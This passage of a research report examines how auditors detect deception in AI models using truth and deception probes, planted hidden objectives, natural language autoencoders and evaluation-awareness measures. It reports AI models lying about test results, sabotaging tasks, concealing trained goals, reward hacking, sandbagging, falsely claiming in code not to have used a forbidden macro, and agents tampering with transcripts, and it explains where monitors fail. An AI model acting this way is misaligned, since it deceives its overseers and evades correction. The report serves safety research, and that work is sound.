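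Researchers often avoid the problem by using a behavioural substitute for belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets a question wrong that it otherwise answers correctly. This assumes that the model still holds the belief when it is told to deceive. Cooney and colleagues count a reply as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the same context.

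They also tested whether a belief shows up in tasks that depend on it. They trained models to assume the user was either a woman or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. They then gave the models tasks that didn't ask about gender, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective has a masculine and a feminine form. Models built on Qwen 3.6 27B applied the trained belief in 78% of cases. An earlier model from another group, trained to treat the user as female, still assumed a man 23% of the time, so it had learned to conceal the user's supposed gender without consistently believing it.

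Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such cases by treating all four criteria as matters of degree. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but they are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. If researchers learned to predict which layer holds the truth value of each kind of sentence, a representation that moves between layers could still be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable beliefs should be over time, and accept that models may have nothing belief-like. They set no thresholds, so a developer who relies on a model's belief in a safety case has to say how far the representation meets each criterion and why that is enough.

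### When an auditor can say that a model stated what it believed false

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, although two failed, and a probe indicates that the agent took its report to be false. The auditor needs evidence that the probe is accurate on other reports, both those where the agent clearly knew whether they were true and some that were honest mistakes. The probe's ratings must also be coherent, at least for this statement and closely related ones. If it rates both "all the tests passed" and "at least one test failed" as false, it has not identified a belief.

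Showing that an agent believes something requires showing that it uses the information, not only that its activations carry it. The log of the failed tests is part of the agent's input, so its activations will probably carry that information even if the agent doesn't use it. If the agent believes that two tests failed, it should act on that belief when the result matters, for instance by trying to repair the code. Pushing the representation towards "all passed" should make the agent stop doing so. The auditor should run this check in the context of the original report. The auditor should also confirm that the probe isn't picking up the user's belief instead, as the probes in the film-review experiment picked up Alice's opinion.

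To support this single accusation, the probe has to work for reports about tests and for the kind of lie in question, but it can fail on other subjects, such as geography. If the developer claims that the agent never states what it believes to be false, the probe has to work for every subject and every kind of lie the safety case covers. A probe that scores 0.55 on sycophantic lies, as Ying and colleagues measured, could not support that claim, however well it did on ordinary facts.

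## Probes that detect deception

To use a truth probe as a lie detector, an auditor has to compare the model's beliefs with its statements. A deception probe doesn't require that comparison, because researchers train it directly on examples of honest and dishonest behaviour. It then flags new activations that resemble those from the dishonest examples. Several of these probes do very well in tests. Before relying on the results, an auditor has to know whether the test cases were really deceptive and what the error rates would mean in deployment.

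### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Much of this work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe. Researchers take a simple fact about, say, the blue whale and present it as the model's own reply. In one copy the prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive person. The reply is the same in both, so any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe cannot learn from whether the sentence turns out to be true. They then find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two kinds of copy. For a new reply, with activations h at each token,

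score = average of (w · h + b) over the reply's tokens

where w · h is the weighted sum of the activations.

A probe flags a reply when the reply's score exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers often score a set of ordinary replies, assume they are honest, and choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed. This sets the false-alarm rate, the share of honest replies that the probe flags. Recall is the share of deceptive replies that it flags, or one minus the miss rate.

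Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the released code had pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and chosen the threshold that 1% of tokens exceeded, without first averaging the scores within each reply. Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose 95 of 100 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other five have a single token scoring 3. Only about 0.05% of the tokens exceed a threshold just above 0, but that threshold flags 5% of the replies. After Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, recall fell to 73.2%.

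Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets with the model Gemma 2 9B. They measured AUROC, which is how well a probe ranks deceptive replies above honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The probe averaged 0.689. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their beliefs under pressure, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank the honest replies as more deceptive. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive replies, but the general probe had learned a different distinction.

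The choice of instructions affected the results far more than the choice of layer or training facts. The best single pair of instructions raised the average to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to match their probes to the kind of deception that worries them. This advice is reasonable for a known threat, but a probe matched in this way cannot support the claim that a model never deceives.

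Cooney and colleagues found that probes also do worse on lies a model is trained to tell than on lies it is prompted to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median score of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. Another probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This second probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt gave models one of the same hidden beliefs, which suggests that the training caused the drop.

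### Probes for knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026) used much more data and larger probes to try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Its dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, an assistant answers truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says yes or no. Saying no after a truthful answer is a falsehood, as is saying yes after a false one, so a probe cannot succeed merely by recognising that the assistant has misbehaved. The labels come from the transcript or from well-known facts, so the same data can be used for many models.

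To monitor an agent, the researchers insert a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They write in each possible answer and calculate

contrast = probe's score for "No" − probe's score for "Yes"

If the agent has just done something unauthorised, "No" is the lie, so the contrast should be high. Taking the difference also cancels anything about the context that raises both scores.

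The main tests used agents built on Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3, three large open models. The tests covered 700 runs from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 from BashArena, two sets of simulated workplaces. Each agent had an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged a larger share of the steps after the sabotage began than the Kimi K3 monitor, with a difference of 25 to 28 percentage points on Qwen3.5-397B.

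The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps of the same test, so the 1% false-alarm rate was not a prediction. A developer would have to set the threshold before deployment and hope that real work produced similar scores. The researchers also chose a different question for each test. BashArena's longer runs caused false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task, and a developer who doesn't know what to look for may not think of the right question. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

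The probes transferred well to several kinds of lie that are impossible to identify from the transcript alone. One test used 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, although the test included only answers that another model had judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. On eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. A simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well, with a median of 0.913.

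One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its prompt said that the user was a business customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2% for users of the free service, so an auditor who tested only that service would not have detected the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its role for free users, does not believe it has the goal of promoting the provider.

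FIBS consists mostly of artificial conversations, and only 5.5% of its transcripts include reasoning. In November, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of realistic agent scenarios from several fields. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform on it as models grow. Realistic scenarios help show whether a probe works on ordinary tasks, but they do not by themselves show what a model believes or why it misleads someone.

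### Probes for reward hacking

Some probes are designed to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as stealing the answers, exploiting a bug or manipulating the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports such shortcuts in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. It covers Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, each tested on three common agent benchmarks.

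The researchers subtracted average activations on one kind of simple synthetic code example from those on another, and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check what the direction represents, they looked for internet text that strongly activated it. One passage described computer makers designing processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. This is evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, rather than something specific to the code examples, but it does not show that the direction causes reward hacking.

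Goodfire says its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors reading the model's written reasoning miss. Its summary of the findings gives no false-alarm rate. Reward hacking also differs from deception. An agent that copies a solution from memory against instructions has cheated, but it deceives someone only if it also hides or denies what it did.

### Examples known to be strategic deception

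*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that nobody can validate a detector of strategic deception without examples that are known to be strategic deception, and that researchers do not yet have them. Whether an example counts depends on what the model wants as well as on what it believes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model could say the same words because it made up a plausible sentence, because it learned to agree with users, or because it wants the user to believe the claim to serve some aim.

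Some misleading behaviour is a conditioned reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door, is let out, and plays in the garden. It may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. The same question arises for models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could predict when such models would switch to harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99. But the models may only have been responding to the trigger. A probe that detects such reflexes perfectly might still miss planned deception. Testing on reflexes might also make a probe that does detect planning look like a failure.

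In other examples, the model may be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor speaking false lines, the model may not be trying to fool anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent might be correct not to flag the denial. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' insider-trading scenario has the same problem, since it gives the model the role of a trading bot called Alpha.

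A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini may have sincerely accepted this identity, in which case it would be a mistake to record its claim to be Qwen as a lie. The researchers found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas telling a model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. Asking Gemini again cannot show whether it is sincere, because a model keeping up a lie would give the same answer.

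### Attempts to get around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues discuss five ways around the problem and find each one useful but insufficient alone.

A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which lets researchers clearly label the response as deceptive. But if they rely on this method, they will label deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. They then can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only words about deception. The method will also become less useful if models learn to deceive without writing down their plans, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without written reasoning.

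Researchers can instead try to train a known belief into a model, for example by training it on many documents that treat the belief as true. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, especially if it is implausible, and researchers have to check whether it has with the same imperfect methods they would use on any other model. Checking is even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose, and these may be easier to detect than the rest.

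Agents in real use offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. But their behaviour usually has more possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that no current model deceived strategically in natural settings. More serious cases have appeared since. Goodfire reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and that models involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Investigators would still have to rule out simpler explanations before using such a case as a labelled example of deception. Shi and colleagues would want evidence that the model had an objective, represented the false belief as a way to achieve it, and chose its output for that reason.

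Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they argue that nobody can confirm it without the missing examples, and that a developer would need confirmation before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

### Whether detecting knowing falsehoods is enough

The remaining proposal is to detect knowing falsehoods and leave intent aside, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. Smith and colleagues see its appeal, because a model that deceives strategically must be able to say things it believes to be false, and falsehoods are much easier to elicit than strategic deception. Such a detector could also be combined with questioning. An agent that secretly deletes a log file has not said anything false, but it will have to lie or confess when asked whether it took any unauthorised action. The FIBS probes detect sabotage this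 way.

This reply to the labelling problem works well for a monitor. An operator who learns that an agent has lied about deleting a file has reason to stop it, whether or not the lie was planned. The reply is less convincing as support for the claim that a model never deceives. Smith and colleagues point out that falsehood has its own versions of the three difficulties, since models can repeat errors learned in training, speak in character or change their beliefs with the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are also not designed to detect statements that are misleading but true. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks and found that all of them test for false content, nine test for the omission of relevant facts, and only three touch on misleading framing. They suggest that a strategic deceiver might prefer misleading framing because it is the hardest to detect and penalise.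 Asking a model about a fact it has omitted can lead it to lie, which a probe could then detect, but someone has to think of the question.

### How low a miss rate the tests can prove

Suppose an auditor accepts the labels. If a probe catches all of n independent deceptive examples, the equation used earlier for model organisms, (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, gives the upper bound m on its miss rate at 95% confidence. For small m, the left-hand side is close to e^(−mn), which gives a convenient rule:

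m ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 examples without a miss. With one miss in n examples, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the auditor would need about 4,700 examples in total.

As with the jailbreak prompts in the harmful-intent test, n can be much smaller than the number of transcripts. The 700 SHADE-Arena runs come from only 14 scenarios. If a probe's success depended entirely on the scenario, even a perfect result would show only that the miss rate was below about 19%. The bound also applies only to deception like that in the tests. A probe that catches 3,000 agents following instructions to sabotage may miss an agent that has its own reasons, and testing more instructed agents would not reveal this. A detector may also weaken when developers optimise a model against it. *Preference Learning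 with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that such training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

### False alarms when deception is rare

If a probe has a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of its alarms that are false depends on how common deception is. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations if the probe also had 90% recall.

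| Share of conversations with deception | Real cases | Real cases caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The top row resembles Goodfire's benchmarks, where at least half of the runs involved reward hacking, so nearly every alarm would be correct. The next row is closer to everyday work with coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in about 2%, and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. At these rates, about a third of the alarms would be false. The catastrophic deception that matters most for safety cases should be far rarer, so almost every alarm would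 be false.

If deception occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009% for half its alarms to be real. The 3 ÷ n rule also applies to false alarms, so showing that the rate is this low would take about 33,000 honest conversations without a false alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. A developer could instead use the probe as a first filter and send its 10,000 or so alarms to a reviewer that costs more per conversation. If the reviewer, like the probe, misses one real case in ten, the two together would catch 81 of the 100 deceptive conversations.

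An auditor also has to check whether the false-alarm rate is per step or per run. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs at 1% of an agent's steps. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 50 steps would trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. But false alarms may cluster in a few runs, so the developer should measure the rate for whole runs.

### What AUROC leaves out

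AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. It is useful for comparing probes because it does not depend on a threshold or on how common deception is. For the same reason, it cannot give the miss rate or the number of false alarms.

Two probes with an AUROC of 0.98 can catch very different amounts of deception at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a hypothetical example, one probe scores 2% of honest examples above every deceptive example and ranks everything else correctly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its threshold lies among those honest examples, so it catches no deception. The other probe scores 2% of deceptive examples below every honest example and ranks the rest correctly. It catches 98% of the deception with no false alarms, but the 2% it misses may be cases of strategic deception, and a threshold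 low enough to catch them would also flag every honest example.

A probe can rank deceptive replies above honest ones fairly well and still classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on models trained to lie, and both had a median AUROC of 0.75. At thresholds set in advance on ordinary replies, one had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the other 0.52, barely better than guessing. An auditor therefore needs the recall and false-alarm rate at a threshold that the developer fixed before the test.

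## Audits of planted objectives and of Claude before release

An auditor has to know what to look for to use a deception probe. With a new model, the auditor often doesn't know this and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong. Researchers can measure how well such investigations work in exercises like the red-blue games described earlier, where investigators search for a planted flaw. Anthropic has also used some of the same tools on Claude models before release, when nobody knew in advance what flaws, if any, they had.

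### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers in place of human judges. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. In the first, the model trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

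Marks and colleagues then had teams investigate the model without telling them what the flaw was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Some techniques in this exercise don't require access to the model's activations. For example, an investigator can make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. A model that has learned to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing other text.

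A later experiment by Bricken and others replaced the teams with AI agents and gives a better idea of what internal features add. The agents succeeded with a feature dictionary trained on the audited model's own training data, which included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on a corpus without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the dictionary may mainly have been a complicated way to search for incriminating data. Building the dictionary that worked required access to the training data, and an auditor with that access could search the data directly.

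### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one planted objective may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents that describe it and others on conversations that demonstrate it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder one gives examples of discreet replies, and the stronger one also penalises confessions.

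The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model it is auditing and use one extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. This standard is generous, because a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right. The table gives the results for chat alone and for some of the tools. With three of these tools, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts for the investigator.

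| Tool | Uses activations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

On average, five tools that read or change activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

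More information can mislead an investigation. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. A confession obtained by altering activations is therefore not proof of a flaw. Agents can also fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, and the dictionary showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

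The dictionary did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with the dictionary added. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when, with a helper, it forced the first words of the model's reply. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 when it made the model write user messages. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

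Given these success rates, an auditor can conclude little from a failed investigation. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has such a hidden behaviour. By the formula used earlier for a silent monitor, one failed investigation at that success rate lowers the chance only to 8%. The best tool on the easiest group succeeded in 86.6% of runs, and a failure at that rate would lower the chance to 1.5%. The auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually across training.

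Investigators without internal access do even worse when a model deliberately underperforms. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten methods of detecting this in an auditing game, and black-box access was not enough to identify which models were underperforming.

### From activations to words and back

A feature dictionary can only describe an activation with entries from a fixed list. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. The method uses two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

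1. Researchers record an activation h from one layer of the model.
2. They insert h into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and the verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a list of numbers, R(z), that should match h.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Researchers measure the reconstruction's accuracy by explained variance, as they do for feature dictionaries. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

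Because the description is the only thing that passes between the two models, it has to carry information about the activation. But it doesn't have to carry that information in a form that people read correctly. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. If s stands for the swap, then

R(s(s(z))) = R(z)

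so the reconstruction error would be exactly the same, while a human reader would take every such description to mean the opposite. In the terms of causal representation learning, the two versions belong to the same equivalence class.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a more extreme form of this in early experiments, when some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the explained variance kept rising. They now begin by training the verbaliser on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise it for drifting too far. This keeps the descriptions readable but may bias them. For the summaries, they prompt Opus to imagine what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of a passage. They say that this deliberately "leads the witness" and that they did not study the effect carefully.

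A description can be wrong in its details and still help the reconstructor. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser mentioned a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not include. The mistake was close enough to the truth to point the reconstructor towards the right kind of activation. When individual claims were deleted from descriptions, reconstruction worsened most for true claims, and more for false claims related to the passage than for unrelated ones. Training can therefore leave errors in place when they are close to the truth. This error is harmless, but an auditor trying to tell an intention to deceive from the recognition of an error needs the exact description.

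### How informative the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions contain anything true, using five settings where the researchers knew what information an activation should hold. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 version improved from 83% to 86% on one task. Any language model that could read the full input would probably do well on these tasks, so they are better for comparing verbalisers than for showing that a verbaliser reveals something hidden.

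The researchers also tested for private codes like the swapped words by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The explained variance fell only slightly, which would be unlikely if the two models relied on a code that depended on particular words. Descriptions also mostly agreed with the features a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations.

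False claims remained common, and further training did not reduce them. Claims about the theme of a passage were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers use these patterns to interpret descriptions, but they could check only claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether the patterns hold for claims about what the model intends or believes, which are the claims an audit depends on.

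Interventions provide some evidence about those. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers edited that description to be about a mouse. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × (R(edited) − R(original)) ÷ ‖R(edited) − R(original)‖

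where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength, the rhyme with "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit produced the intended rhyme only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. This shows that the description captured something that influences the model's plan, though not that every part of it was correct.

### Finding the root cause without the training data

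Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave natural language autoencoders to an agent investigating the planted model that exploits its graders. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just that it puts chocolate in too many recipes. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it did not know about the original auditing game.

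Agents with this tool could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with unexpected chocolate and read descriptions of the activations during the reply. Some of these described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model bias. The verbaliser's training data did not include the documents about the Oxford study, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them. A feature dictionary trained on the same generic data did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the behaviours.

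This goes further than the earlier results, where success depended on having the training data, but it still depended on choices that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might get wrong. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Verbalisers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the overall concept. For Opus 4.6, the verbaliser in the main tests also read a layer two-thirds of the way through. An auditor who read only a layer at that depth in the model with the planted objective would have missed the explanation that won the game.

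The tool also helped less when agents had an easier way to investigate. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the Oxford documents, found them almost immediately, and the descriptions were nearly a distraction. Agents with all of the training data did worse because they tended to search the later stages, where they expected misalignment to begin. The descriptions helped these agents find the cause, but did not significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found in any setting.

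### Diagnosing faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The clearest success was with early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that obviously suggested it. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed a later mention of vodka to champagne, which suggests that the vodka had not caused the switch.

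The descriptions made it seem that the model was fixated on the user's "real" first language. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. The faulty data would be just as good an explanation without the descriptions, so readers can accept the diagnosis without trusting the verbaliser, which only suggested where to look.

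Another case is less conclusive. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different answer. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did.

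The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude from its absence at earlier tokens that the model was noticing a discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where the number came from, but it provides much less support for the conclusion that there was no plan. That conclusion assumes that a plan would have appeared in the verbaliser's descriptions.

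### Evaluation awareness that Claude did not mention

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this method can be, using figures from the system card Anthropic released with Opus 4.6. When AISI asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

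Questioning the model afterwards may also prompt it to notice clues that it missed at the time. Reading activations from the original interaction avoids this problem. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

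The researchers can't check such a description against what the model believed, so they tried three changes that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they read the descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's output and counted it as showing test awareness if any description referred to an evaluation.

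First they compared tests with ordinary use. The model counted as aware of being tested in two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. But with only 50 coding sessions, the true background rate could be as high as about 12%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation may not differ from the rate in ordinary use.

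Next they steered the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. The measured rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering changes the same activations that the verbaliser reads. The verbaliser might detect the added direction even if the model's belief had not changed.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite test questions to sound more natural. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On all 11 evaluations, the measured rate was the same or lower after the rewrite, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

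Together, these results are good evidence that the descriptions track something about whether the model is in a test, but they don't fully establish what. A description such as "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as showing test awareness because it names a coding benchmark. But a model can recognise a question's format without concluding that it is being tested, and it can reach that conclusion without changing its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

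A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview contained a different kind of hidden reasoning. The task forbade macros, but the model used one and wrote a line of code stating that it had not. According to the descriptions, the model did this to mislead a program that would grade the answer. The model's written output never mentioned this. An auditor can confirm that the line is false by reading the script, and so needs the descriptions only for the motive.

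The researchers had no independent check on the motive in that transcript, but they studied a similar situation in Opus 4.6. A user asks for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Without the formula, the model always gives an odd number. With it, the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward, though the descriptions do. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they used a random direction. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so this is fairly strong evidence that the description captured information the model was using. However, the effect is brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of Opus 4.6. The transcript also came from a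 different model, so this result supports its description only indirectly.

### Testing detectors on a model that marks its suspicion

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the ground truth that the Claude audits lacked. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed mentions of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. A researcher can then run a detector on the activations before the symbol appears and check the result against the symbol.

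The researchers tested ten linear probes, 22 measurements based on the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles. The Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is in an evaluation. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. No method consistently did better than chance.

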